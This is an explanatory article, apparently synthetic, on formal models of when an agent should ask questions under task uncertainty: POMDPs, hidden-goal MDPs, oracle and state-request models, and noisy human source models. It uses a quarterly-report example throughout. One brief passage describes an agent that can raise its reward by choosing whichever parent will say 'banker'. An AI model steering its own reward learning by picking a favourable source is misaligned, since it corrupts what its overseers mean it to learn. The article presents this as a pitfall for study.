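# How agents ask humans or other sources for information when their task is uncertain

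## Acting in steps when the task is not fully specified

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. It may be a robot that clears desks, or a language model that opens files, runs code and writes up the result. Such work takes many steps, and the person who assigns it seldom specifies everything that determines whether the result is good. *Task uncertainty* is the agent's lack of knowledge about the goal, the reward, the constraints, or other facts that success depends on.

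An agent can reduce its task uncertainty by asking questions. A *question* is any action that requests information from a *source*, which may be a person, a database, a sensor or another model. Each question has a *question cost*, which is the money, time, attention or share of a fixed budget it takes from the agent or the person. An agent that never asks will sometimes do the wrong task, but asking about everything leaves the person with most of the work. Researchers in planning, robotics and machine learning use a small family of mathematical models to study how much an agent should ask.

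### Markov decision processes

The basic model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the agent picks an action based on the current state of the world, the world moves to a new state according to transition probabilities, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. For an agent that compiles a report, the state might record the tables it has loaded and the pages it has written. Loading a table is an action, and the chance that the database times out is one of the transition probabilities.

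*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of ending in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

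A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action for each state. Its value from a state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows:

$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_\pi(s')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is equivalent to assuming that the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. An optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state, and a standard algorithm called value iteration finds one. It sets every state's value to zero, then repeatedly goes through the states and updates their values. For each action in a state, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the state the action leads to, and the highest total becomes the state's new value. It stops when the values barely change.

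All of this assumes that someone has specified the reward function $R$. Value iteration finds an excellent policy for whatever reward function it is given, even if that function is wrong.

### Partial observability and belief

An agent in an MDP always knows its current state. Kaelbling and colleagues contrast this with a robot in a large office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, and whose wheels sometimes carry it too far. They model such a robot with a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

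Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief* $b$, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$ it computes a new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the rest, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

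To illustrate the rule, suppose a robot is in a row of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, but the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If a wall blocks its way, it stays put. After the move, it does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. If it had started in square 2, it would probably have reached the goal, so it most likely started in square 1 and moved to square 2, or started in square 4 and was stopped by the wall.

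The belief sums up everything useful in the agent's past, so a policy for a POMDP can map beliefs to actions. The expected reward of an action under a belief is an average over the states, each weighted by its probability:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

A POMDP makes no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues list asking for directions, reading a map and searching for a landmark as ways to gather information, but note that in general every action has both effects. Stopping to ask delays a robot's arrival, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. The hidden part of the state can be what somebody wants as well as a location.

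### Four kinds of missing knowledge

The agent may not know the **goal or reward**. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a hidden quantity $\omega$ determines the reward function $R^\omega$. In one task, $\omega$ is the location of a square of blue tape. During training, the agent has access to $\omega$ and can learn how to pursue each possible goal. After deployment, it relies on human feedback to learn which goal applies.

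The agent may not know the **constraints**, meaning what the person wants it to leave alone. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) deals with "negative side effects", immediate, undesired effects that the agent's model omits. For example, if the reward counts only the finished report, a policy that overwrites last quarter's file while producing it can still be optimal. Mathematically, constraints are part of the goal, because a missing constraint is a missing penalty in $R$. In practice, a missing constraint is harder to notice than an ambiguous goal. The agent can compare two readings of an ambiguous goal, but instructions that omit a constraint may look complete.

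The **current state** may be hidden, as it is for the office robot and for a report-writing agent that cannot tell whether a sales table is up to date.

Finally, the agent may not know **how the world responds**, that is, the transition probabilities $T$. This differs from ordinary chance, where the odds are known but the outcome is not, as when a gambler throws a die known to be fair. An agent can usually learn the odds from experience, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies worlds with "traps", where a single mistake does permanent damage.

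Real instructions tend to leave both the reward and the environment uncertain. *Asking Before Acting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has to pack up items in an office. The vague instruction leaves its reward underspecified, and the robot also does not know where the notebook is. The paper's model combines all the unknowns into one "context" $c$, which determines both the transition probabilities and the reward function.

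### The quarterly report

Suppose a manager tells an agent to build the quarterly report. The company's fiscal year does not start in January, so "quarter" could mean a fiscal quarter or a calendar quarter. Based on what it knows about such requests, the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the fiscal quarter and 0.4 to the calendar quarter. The right report is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0.

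The hidden state is the manager's meaning, and the belief is the pair (0.6, 0.4). If the agent starts work at once, the averaging rule gives

$$\rho(b,\text{fiscal}) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

$$\rho(b,\text{calendar}) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

Its best immediate action is therefore the fiscal report, which is worth 6 on average. Six times in ten the manager gets a report worth 10, and four times in ten a competent report on the wrong three months, which is worth 0.

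Some methods avoid having to estimate probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume only a set of reward functions that the person might have. They measure a policy by its *regret*, the gap between what it earns and what the best policy for the true reward would earn, and choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the report example, committing to either reading risks a regret of 10. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of 5 whichever meaning is true, so the coin toss is better by their criterion. Under the 0.6 and 0.4 belief, the coin toss is worth 5, which is 1 less than the fiscal report, but its expected regret does not depend on those probabilities being right.

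### What the agent can find out by looking

A diligent agent might hope to settle the matter by studying the company's data more closely. That will not work if the data look the same under both readings. Suppose the agent opens a sales table and finds some figure that had probability $q$ of appearing there. The manager's choice of words has no influence on past sales, so $q$ is the same in both cases, and the belief update gives

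$$b'(\text{fiscal}) = \frac{0.6\,q}{0.6\,q + 0.4\,q} = 0.6$$

An agent could read every table in the company and still have 0.6 confidence in its interpretation of the task. It also can't discover a manager's objection to deleting an old file by checking the disk, because the deletion has the same effect there whether or not the manager objects.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) defines a world-model as a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function, which leaves the states, actions, starting state and transition probabilities. The same world-model is compatible with any reward function over its states and actions, so an agent can know exactly how the world works without knowing what to do in it.

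Many learning algorithms avoid this difficulty by letting the agent see its reward after each step. Regan and Boutilier call observable reward a "convenient fiction". They note that transition probabilities are often fairly stable within a field of application, and an agent can learn them from data. Rewards, however, vary from user to user, and nobody can observe them directly unless success has a simple, objective measure. An agent that files the wrong report, for example, doesn't receive a numerical penalty.

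The argument holds only when the agent's surroundings contain no evidence of what the person wants, and often they contain some. Last year's report may be in a shared folder, or the request may mention a board meeting that follows the fiscal calendar. Human behaviour is also evidence, but the agent has to interpret it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* is about an observer who has to infer both what a person wants and how that person plans. If the manager once filed a calendar-quarter report, the company may have needed that version, or the manager may have made a mistake.

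Requiring a complete specification in advance does little to solve the problem, and Regan and Boutilier give three reasons. People find it extremely hard to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences, a full reward function needs such numbers for every state and action, and people easily confuse a state's own value with its value as a step toward other states. They also find that an agent can often identify an optimal or nearly optimal policy from a very imprecise reward function. For example, the manager does not have to specify how much every detail of the report matters if only the meaning of "quarter" affects which report the agent should build.

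### Guess, investigate or ask

This leaves the agent three responses. It can **guess**, which means acting on its present belief. Guessing is sensible when the same action is best under every likely reading, or when a mistake does little harm. Kaelbling and colleagues show how the stakes change this with their tiger problem, in which an agent faces two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives −100. With even odds, opening a door has an expected reward of $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$. Listening at the doors gives a reward of −1, so listening is far better, even though the agent mishears 15 percent of the time.

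The agent can **investigate** by looking for evidence itself. The report-writing agent, for example, might search the shared folder for earlier reports. This avoids interrupting the manager, but it takes time and may find nothing.

An agent can also **ask**. Chen and colleagues compared asking with unaided search in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks in which an agent has to find and handle objects. In situations unlike the training data, a GPT-3.5 agent that could ask questions succeeded in 85 percent of tasks, compared with 65 percent for the same model under ReAct, a prompting method that has the model reason before it acts. A second language model, which had a description of where the objects were, answered the agent's questions, so the 20-point gain reflects access to a well-informed source. Search could also have supplied the missing information eventually, which is not true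 of a manager's unrecorded intention.

Designers of an agent that can ask questions must decide what it may ask. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a given number. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, the person chooses between two actions. Chen and colleagues allow any question in ordinary language, which suits a question like "fiscal or calendar?" but gives the agent far more possible questions to consider.

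The designer also has to decide who answers the agent's questions. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) give the agent an "oracle", a human or a highly accurate sensor, that reveals its exact state. Few real sources are so reliable, and a colleague of the manager might answer confidently and be wrong. An agent that chooses its source can also influence the answer it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes an agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each of two careers, banker and doctor, and can learn the "correct" one from either its mother or its father. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the parents would give different answers, the agent can gain by asking the one who will say "banker".

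Asking a question also carries a penalty. The agent with two parents loses 0.1 on every turn, including those it spends walking over to ask. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso set a fixed penalty for each consultation. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats an expert's answers as scarce and the agent's own actions as plentiful, so it looks for a good policy with as few questions as possible. Whatever form the penalty takes, the designer has to weigh it against the value of information, which is the expected gain in reward from acting with an answer instead of without one.

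### Origins

Planning research first dealt with observations that use up resources in factory maintenance. According to Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications*, some of the earliest POMDP studies, from 1968 onward, concerned machines whose inspection takes up staff time and halts production. Bayer's *Approximation Algorithms for Solving Cost Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1999) later separated observations that carry a penalty from actions that change the world. The idea of asking a teacher came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring. Kosoy credits the "ask for help" setting to Jeffery Clouse's 1997 technical report *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, which has the same title as Clouse's 1996 dissertation. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues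 describe a version in which the learner asks which action to take whenever its value estimates for the available actions are close together.

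## Adding questions to the decision model

To let an agent ask what "quarter" means, a designer has to add the question to a Markov decision process as an action the agent can take, and the source as a part of the world that responds. It helps to start from a model that keeps the unknown facts about the task separate from the state of the world.

### Contexts

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a *contextual MDP* as a tuple $(C, S, A, \mathcal{M}(c))$. $C$ is a set of contexts, and $\mathcal{M}$ assigns each context $c$ its own MDP, with transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a,c)$ and rewards $r(s,a,c)$. These MDPs share the states $S$ and actions $A$. The context is a "hidden static parameter", such as the age of a website visitor, which affects how the visitor responds to each page but does not change during the visit.

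A designer could instead make the context an ordinary part of the state. Hallak and colleagues object that this splits the states into blocks with no transitions between them, because the context never changes during a run. Storing a separate transition table for each context is more compact.

Their agent cannot ask questions, so it has to infer the context from how the world behaves, and it loses some reward in every run before it succeeds. Its total regret, compared with an agent that knows the context from the start, therefore grows in proportion to the number of runs, even after it has learned exactly how each context works. A question can shorten the period in which the agent loses reward because it doesn't yet know the context.

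### A question as an action

Chen and colleagues extend the contextual MDP with a human or other external source. They enlarge the sets of states and actions:

$$S^U = S \cup \mathcal{L}_{ans}, \qquad A^U = A \cup \mathcal{L}_{ask}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{ask}$ contains every possible question in natural language, $\mathcal{L}_{ans}$ contains every possible answer, and the superscript $U$ marks the enlarged sets. In context $c$, the source $\mathcal{H}_c$ takes a question and returns information. The source depends on the context because a manager who means the fiscal quarter will answer differently from one who means the calendar quarter.

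The transition rule then has two parts:

$$p_U(s' \mid s,a,c,\mathcal{H}_c) = p(s' \mid s,a,c)\,\mathbb{1}_{a \in A} + p(\mathcal{H}_c(a)=s')\,\mathbb{1}_{a \in \mathcal{L}_{ask}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 otherwise, so only one part applies at a time. If the agent opens a file, the left-hand part applies and the world changes as in any contextual MDP. If the agent asks a question, the right-hand part gives the probability that the source's answer is $s'$, and that answer becomes the next state.

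This rule has two weaknesses. First, the part for questions does not contain $s$, so the answer cannot depend on what has happened so far. If a robot moves a notebook and then asks where the notebook is, the probabilities of the possible answers are the same as before the move. Second, a state is now either a situation in the world or an answer, not both. Just after an answer, the state no longer records where the robot is standing, which affects the result of the robot's next movement.

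Chen and colleagues' agent makes up for the missing record by using the whole history of instructions, states and actions in its policy. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining the state as a pair $(w,h)$, where $w$ is the state of the world and $h$ is the conversation so far. A physical action changes only $w$, while a message adds to $h$.

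Chen and colleagues' definition also sets no penalty for asking questions. They say the agent should ideally ask only when necessary, but the reward function doesn't enforce this. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 indirectly penalizes each question, because asking delays all later rewards by a step, but if $\gamma$ is 1, the agent can keep asking forever without penalty.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write the cost into the reward:

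$$R = G(s,\theta) - C(a^{\text{user}}, a^{\text{agent}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the user's intent, which serves as the context, and $G$ is the reward for the final result. The function $C$, which the user can adjust, covers the effort of reading a question, writing an answer or dealing with a wrong action. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains language-model agents to clarify requests, instead scores each complete run and includes any penalties the benchmark sets for interaction.

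### The quarterly report as a POMDP

Since the agent cannot see the context, the extended model is a POMDP. Its full state is $(c,w,h)$, and only $c$ is hidden. For the quarterly report, the parts are as follows.

| Part of the model | Quarterly report |
|---|---|
| Context $c$, hidden | The manager means "fiscal" or "calendar" |
| World $w$, visible | No report yet, fiscal report delivered, or calendar report delivered |
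| Conversation $h$, visible | The request, plus any questions and answers |
| Actions | Build the fiscal report, build the calendar report, or ask "fiscal or calendar?" |
| Transitions | Building changes $w$, asking adds to $h$, and $c$ stays the same |
| Source | The manager truthfully names $c$ |
| Reward | 10 if the delivered report matches $c$ and 0 if it does not, minus $k$ for each question |
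| Initial belief | 0.6 for fiscal and 0.4 for calendar |

A POMDP must start from a probability distribution over contexts, called the initial belief. This is an extra assumption, since Hallak and colleagues deliberately assume no such distribution.

When the agent asks question $q$ and receives answer $y$, it updates its belief about the context with the usual rule, treating the answer as an observation:

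$$b'(c) = \frac{p(\mathcal{H}_c(q)=y)\,b(c)}{\sum_{\tilde c} p(\mathcal{H}_{\tilde c}(q)=y)\,b(\tilde c)}$$

If the manager answers "fiscal", the new probability of the fiscal reading is $(1 \times 0.6)/(1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.4) = 1$. Unlike the contents of the sales tables, the manager's answer is informative because its probability depends on $c$.

Suppose there is no explicit penalty for asking ($k = 0$) and the discount factor is 0.95. Building the fiscal report at once is worth 6. Asking first and building the right report one step later is worth $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$. Asking the same question twice would reduce this to about 9.03, so discounting alone makes the agent stop after one question. Discounting doesn't account for the manager's time, however, so a designer who wants to include it has to set $k$ separately.

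As before, the agent does not observe its reward. In some models it can accept a penalty to observe the reward, which makes the reward another source of information.

The POMDP also needs the probabilities $p(\mathcal{H}_c(q)=y)$, which describe how the source answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start from an assistance game, in which the human and the agent share a reward function that only the human knows at first. They turn this game into a POMDP by fixing the human's policy, so the best policy for the POMDP is best only if the human behaves as the model assumes.

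Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that exact planning in a POMDP is intractable, and that existing solvers cannot handle interactions and goals in natural language. Much of the recent work on language models uses the POMDP to state the problem and then trains a policy directly on the conversation. In *IntentRL* (2026), which concerns agents for open-ended research, the hidden state is the user's complete intent and each action is the next clarifying question. The agent in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) can think, clarify or answer, and it too relies on the history without computing a belief. Skipping the belief loses no information in principle, because the agent would compute it from the same history, but the designer no longer has an explicit probability to check or to weigh against the question cost.

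### Paying to see the state

Other models restrict what the agent can ask, which makes them easier to solve. Several allow only one question, "What is the current state?", and assume a perfect answer.

In the oracular POMDPs of Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, the agent gets observations only from an oracle. At each time step it either acts on the world or consults the oracle, which reveals the exact state in exchange for a fixed penalty. The planner can exploit this separation between gathering information and acting. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of "action-states" and did far better than an earlier approximate method. *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (2008) describes one shortcut, in which the planner solves the underlying MDP, where the state is always visible, and uses that solution to compare the value of consulting the oracle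 with the value of acting.

Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, let the agent decide with every action whether to observe the result. Observing carries a penalty but shows the agent the exact new state; otherwise it sees nothing. One of their examples is a doctor in intensive care who has to decide when another blood test is worth the burden on the patient and the hospital.

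This restriction makes learning easier. In a general POMDP, an agent that does not know how observations relate to states can never be sure which states it has visited, so it struggles to estimate the transition probabilities. Nam and colleagues' agent can accept a reward penalty to observe every step for a fixed number of episodes, learn the transitions as it would in an ordinary MDP, and then plan when observing is worth the penalty. They prove that, with high probability, the number of episodes in which this method performs clearly worse than the optimum is at most polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) shows that these problems are a special case of a wider class. Every action comes in two versions, one that reveals the state and one that does not, and the reward includes the penalty for observing.

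*Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the free but imperfect observations of an ordinary POMDP and lets the agent request the exact state for a cost $c > 0$ (here $c$ does not denote a context). The agent sees the state and then acts within the same time step.

An ordinary POMDP allows only one action per step, so the straightforward conversion splits each step in two. The agent decides whether to request the state in one half and acts in the other. This doubles the number of time steps, and also the number of states, because each state has to record which half the agent is in. The discount factor for a half-step is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so a whole step still discounts later rewards by $\gamma$. Treating the request as one more ordinary action would avoid the doubling, but it would change the problem by making every request delay later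 rewards by a full step. In the report example, that delay lowers the value from 10 to 9.5.

The conversion creates more work for planners that search a tree of possible futures. When such a planner expands one belief in an ordinary POMDP, it adds $|A| \cdot |\Omega|$ nodes, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible observations. With state requests, it adds $(1+n) \cdot |A| \cdot |\Omega|$ nodes, where $n$ is the number of states the agent considers possible. The increase occurs because each state that a request might reveal needs its own branch. With 50 possible states, the planner adds 51 times as many nodes as it would without requests.

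Many of these branches are identical, however, because once a request has revealed the state, it does not matter how the agent got there. Avalos and colleagues' planner, AEMS-SR, stores each resulting belief once and reuses it. They tested it in a simulated delivery task with three corridors and half a second of planning per action. AEMS-SR earned an average return of 2.49, compared with 0.98 for AEMS, the tree-based planner it extends, which tended to leave the room without delivering anything. With seven corridors, AEMS-SR also left the room immediately, until the researchers let it improve its stored value estimates while planning.

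The option to ask later can also change which ordinary action is best now. In a small example from Avalos and colleagues, action 1 is the best first action both for an agent that always sees the state and for one that never can. If the agent can request the state at cost $c$, action 1 is worth the larger of 5 and $10-2c$, while action 2 is worth $9-c$. At a cost of 2, the values are 6 and 7, so the agent should choose action 2. A designer therefore cannot take a policy planned without questions and just let the agent ask whenever it is unsure.

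These models suit states that keep changing better than tasks that stay the same. Avalos and colleagues point out that in many standard test problems, a single request removes the uncertainty for good and makes the problem trivial. The same would be true of the manager's meaning if one request revealed everything about the task, because the agent would only have to decide whether and when to make it. Real answers usually settle one part of a task and leave others open. A request that reveals the whole state cannot represent such partial answers.

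Asking a question can also affect what happens later. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the next state depends on whether the agent took a measurement as well as on its other action. A designer could use this to model a manager who replies more slowly after several interruptions. A fixed penalty per question would not capture this effect, because the harm comes later and depends on what the agent still needs to know.

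### Hidden goals

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, assume that the assisting agent can observe the full state of the world but not the user's goal. Their *hidden-goal MDP* is a tuple $\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G\rangle$. $S$ is the set of world states, $G$ is a finite set of goals, and $A$ and $A'$ are the actions of the user and the agent. The transitions $T$ and rewards $R$ can both depend on the goal. The user's policy $\pi$, which need not be good, gives the probability of each user action in a given state with a given goal. $I_S$ and $I_G$ are the probabilities of the starting states and goals.

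The user and the agent take turns, and the goal stays fixed for the whole episode. The agent sees everything the user does. If the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, the agent multiplies its probability for each goal $g$ by $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A manager who opens the fiscal calendar therefore gives the agent evidence about the goal without being asked.

Fern and colleagues expected users' actions to reveal their goals quickly in many applications, and did not include questions in their experiments. However, their model can represent a question as one of the agent's actions in $A'$ and the answer as the user's next action, where $\pi$ gives the probability of each answer.

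Fern and colleagues show that a hidden-goal MDP is, in the worst case, as hard to solve as a general POMDP, even though its only hidden part never changes during an episode. They study the problem of deciding whether any policy, including one that uses the whole history, can reach a target expected total reward in a given number of steps, where that number is at most proportional to the model's size. For general POMDPs, this problem was already known to be *PSPACE-complete*, or among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. For POMDPs with deterministic dynamics, Littman had shown it to be *NP-complete*, or among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

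For hidden-goal MDPs, the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the dynamics are deterministic, because the user's policy can still be random and play the same role as random dynamics. In the proof, the agent and the user take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. The hidden goal is one clause, and the agent is rewarded at the end if that clause is true. The user sets variables at random, so the agent learns nothing useful about the goal in time to act on it. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones.

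They therefore also study a narrower model, the *helper-action MDP*. Before each of the user's actions, the agent offers help with one particular action, such as a shortcut to a folder. If that action suits the user's goal, the user takes it and the agent earns 1. If not, the user carries on and loses nothing. Their complexity results for this model are:

| Conditions on the helper-action MDP | Problem | Result |
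|---|---|---|
| None | Reaching a target expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Deterministic environment, and a constant limit on how many actions suit the user in any state | Minimising worst-case regret over a finite number of steps | NP-complete |
| Deterministic environment, and at most one suitable action for each state and goal | Minimising worst-case regret | Solvable in polynomial time |

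Regret here is the reward the agent misses compared with an assistant that knows the goal, and it equals the number of offers the user rejects. Fern and colleagues prove that a simple *myopic* rule, which does not plan beyond the current offer, keeps this number low. The agent tracks the goals still consistent with the user's behaviour and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each rejected offer at least halves the total initial probability of the remaining goals. With eight equally likely folders, the agent can therefore make at most three wrong offers.

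In general, the myopic rule's expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of uncertainty that is never more than $\log_2 |G|$. In some helper-action MDPs, every policy has an expected regret of at least half of $\log_2 |G|$, so no method can do much better in all cases. If at most one action suits the user for each state and goal, the rule earns the highest possible expected reward.

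These guarantees depend on wrong offers being harmless, so they do not cover the quarterly report, where a wrong guess wastes the work and leaves the manager without the right document. Asking a question can make planning easier here, because once the agent knows the goal, it only has to solve an ordinary MDP. But to decide exactly whether a question is worth asking, the agent also has to know how well it could do without asking, which can be hard to compute.

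### Choosing a model

If the agent is unsure about the state of the world, such as whether a sales table is up to date, a model that penalizes each observation fits well. The answer can become outdated, so the agent has to plan when to look again. If the agent is unsure about the task, a contextual or hidden-goal model is usually simpler. With 1,000 visible world states and two possible meanings of "quarter", the full POMDP has at least 2,000 states, but the agent only has to track one number, the probability that the manager means the fiscal quarter. If the agent is unsure about both, it needs a belief over combinations of task and world state.

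An old answer gradually loses its value if the unknown can change. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes a context drawn once per episode from one that changes during the episode. Suppose the manager says "fiscal", and the intended meaning has a 10 percent chance of switching each week. The agent's confidence in that answer falls from 1 to 0.9 after one week and to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ after two. At some point it becomes worth asking again.

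People in informal studies switched goals partway through, so the researchers assigned the goals in a later study with 12 participants, reported in the 2006 version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full task specification fixed but adds a changing "intent state" that tracks what the user has revealed or refined so far. One simulated shopper starts by wanting "something to keep him busy", although the specification is a particular toy excavator. In this model, the same question can get a vague answer early in the conversation and a precise one later.

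Finally, the designer should consider whether the possible answers can be listed in advance. *MIGU* (2026) describes a robot that either carries out its most likely interpretation of an instruction or asks a yes-or-no question about a detail such as an object's colour or position. Because there are only two possible answers, the robot can work out what it would believe after each. To keep the calculation small, it considers only the most likely interpretations that together account for at least 90 percent of its belief. By its own estimate, there can be up to a 10 percent chance that it has dropped the interpretation the person meant.

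An agent cannot do such a complete calculation for open-ended questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a small set of possible intents, score how well each fits the conversation, and simulate how a user with that intent would answer. This lets the agent consider almost any question, but its estimates depend on which intents the language model proposes. If it proposes only the fiscal and calendar quarters, the agent cannot consider that a manager might mean the three months since the last board meeting until the manager mentions it.

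## Describing the source that answers

An agent needs a *source model* to learn anything from an answer. This model gives the probability of each possible answer under each possible meaning of the task. So far in the quarterly report example, the manager has always replied and told the truth. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso assume the same of their oracle. This assumption keeps planning simple, but Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey point out in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (2011) that real people may be away or busy, sometimes answer incorrectly, and differ in how much an interruption disrupts them.

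### Correct but sometimes absent

Rosenthal and colleagues' robots lose track of where they are in a building and ask people in nearby offices. Their model, the *human observation provider POMDP* (HOP-POMDP), gives each person an availability $\alpha$, which is the probability that the person answers at all, and an accuracy $\eta$, which is the probability that an answer is correct. A question can therefore end in three ways:

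$$P(\text{correct}) = \alpha\eta, \qquad P(\text{wrong}) = \alpha(1-\eta), \qquad P(\text{silence}) = 1-\alpha$$

A source with $\eta = 1$ sometimes doesn't answer, but its answers are always correct. If the manager answers 70 percent of messages regardless of which quarter they mean, silence is equally likely under both readings, so the agent learns no more from it than from the sales tables.

Availability still affects what the agent should plan. Rosenthal and colleagues modelled part of their building, including 37 offices, using availability data from an earlier study. The HOP-POMDP policy sent the robot on a longer route that passed more people who were likely to be in. If an oracle could answer everywhere, the robot would have had no reason to take the longer route.

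The HOP-POMDP penalizes the robot for a question only if someone answers, on the assumption that a person who does not respond was not bothered. The robot therefore risks little penalty by trying people who are rarely in. The assumption fits a knock on the door of an empty office better than a message to a manager, who may read it, lose their train of thought and still not reply.

### Noisy answers

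Now suppose the agent asks a colleague of the manager, who always replies but is right only 80 percent of the time. If the colleague says "fiscal", Bayes' rule raises the agent's initial belief of 0.6 to

$$b'(\text{fiscal}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.857$$

If the colleague says "calendar", it gives

$$b'(\text{calendar}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.32}{0.44} \approx 0.727$$

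The belief in "calendar" after that answer ends up lower because the agent initially leaned towards "fiscal". The value of such an answer depends on what the agent would do with it. If the colleague is sometimes absent, the results are the same whenever an answer arrives, because $\alpha$ appears in every term and cancels.

An agent with a noisy sensor can measure again, as the agent in the tiger problem can keep listening at the doors. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that this does not work with people, because asking someone the same question again does not produce a different observation. If the colleague says "fiscal" twice and the agent treats the two answers as independent, its belief rises to

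$$\frac{0.8^2 \times 0.6}{0.8^2 \times 0.6 + 0.2^2 \times 0.4} = 0.96$$

The colleague has only repeated an opinion, so the belief should stay at 0.857. A belief of 0.96 would be right if two colleagues had said "fiscal" and their errors were independent, but not if both had heard the same rumour.

### The noisy-choice formula

A fixed accuracy ignores how much depends on the answer. Many models assume instead that people make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual formula makes the probability of an answer $y$ in context $c$ proportional to the exponential of its value:

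$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(y,c))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\beta\, v(y',c))}$$

Here $v(y,c)$ is the value of giving answer $y$ when $c$ is true, such as the reward the agent would earn by following it. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the source picks the best answer. At $\beta = 0$ the source answers at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always gives the best answer. Researchers call such a source "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann-rational".

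*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives an example in which the source chooses among three suggestions worth 5, 4 and 3. With $\beta = 0$, it makes each suggestion with a probability of one third. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\beta = 5$, it makes the best suggestion more than 99 percent of the time.

When there are only two answers and their values differ by $\Delta$, the probability of choosing the better one is $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. In the report example $\Delta$ is 10, so a $\beta$ of about 0.14 describes the colleague who is right 80 percent of the time. On a question where the two values differ by only 1, the same colleague would be right about 53 percent of the time. The meaning of $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer doubles every reward and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, the model describes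 a person who chooses the better answer more often.

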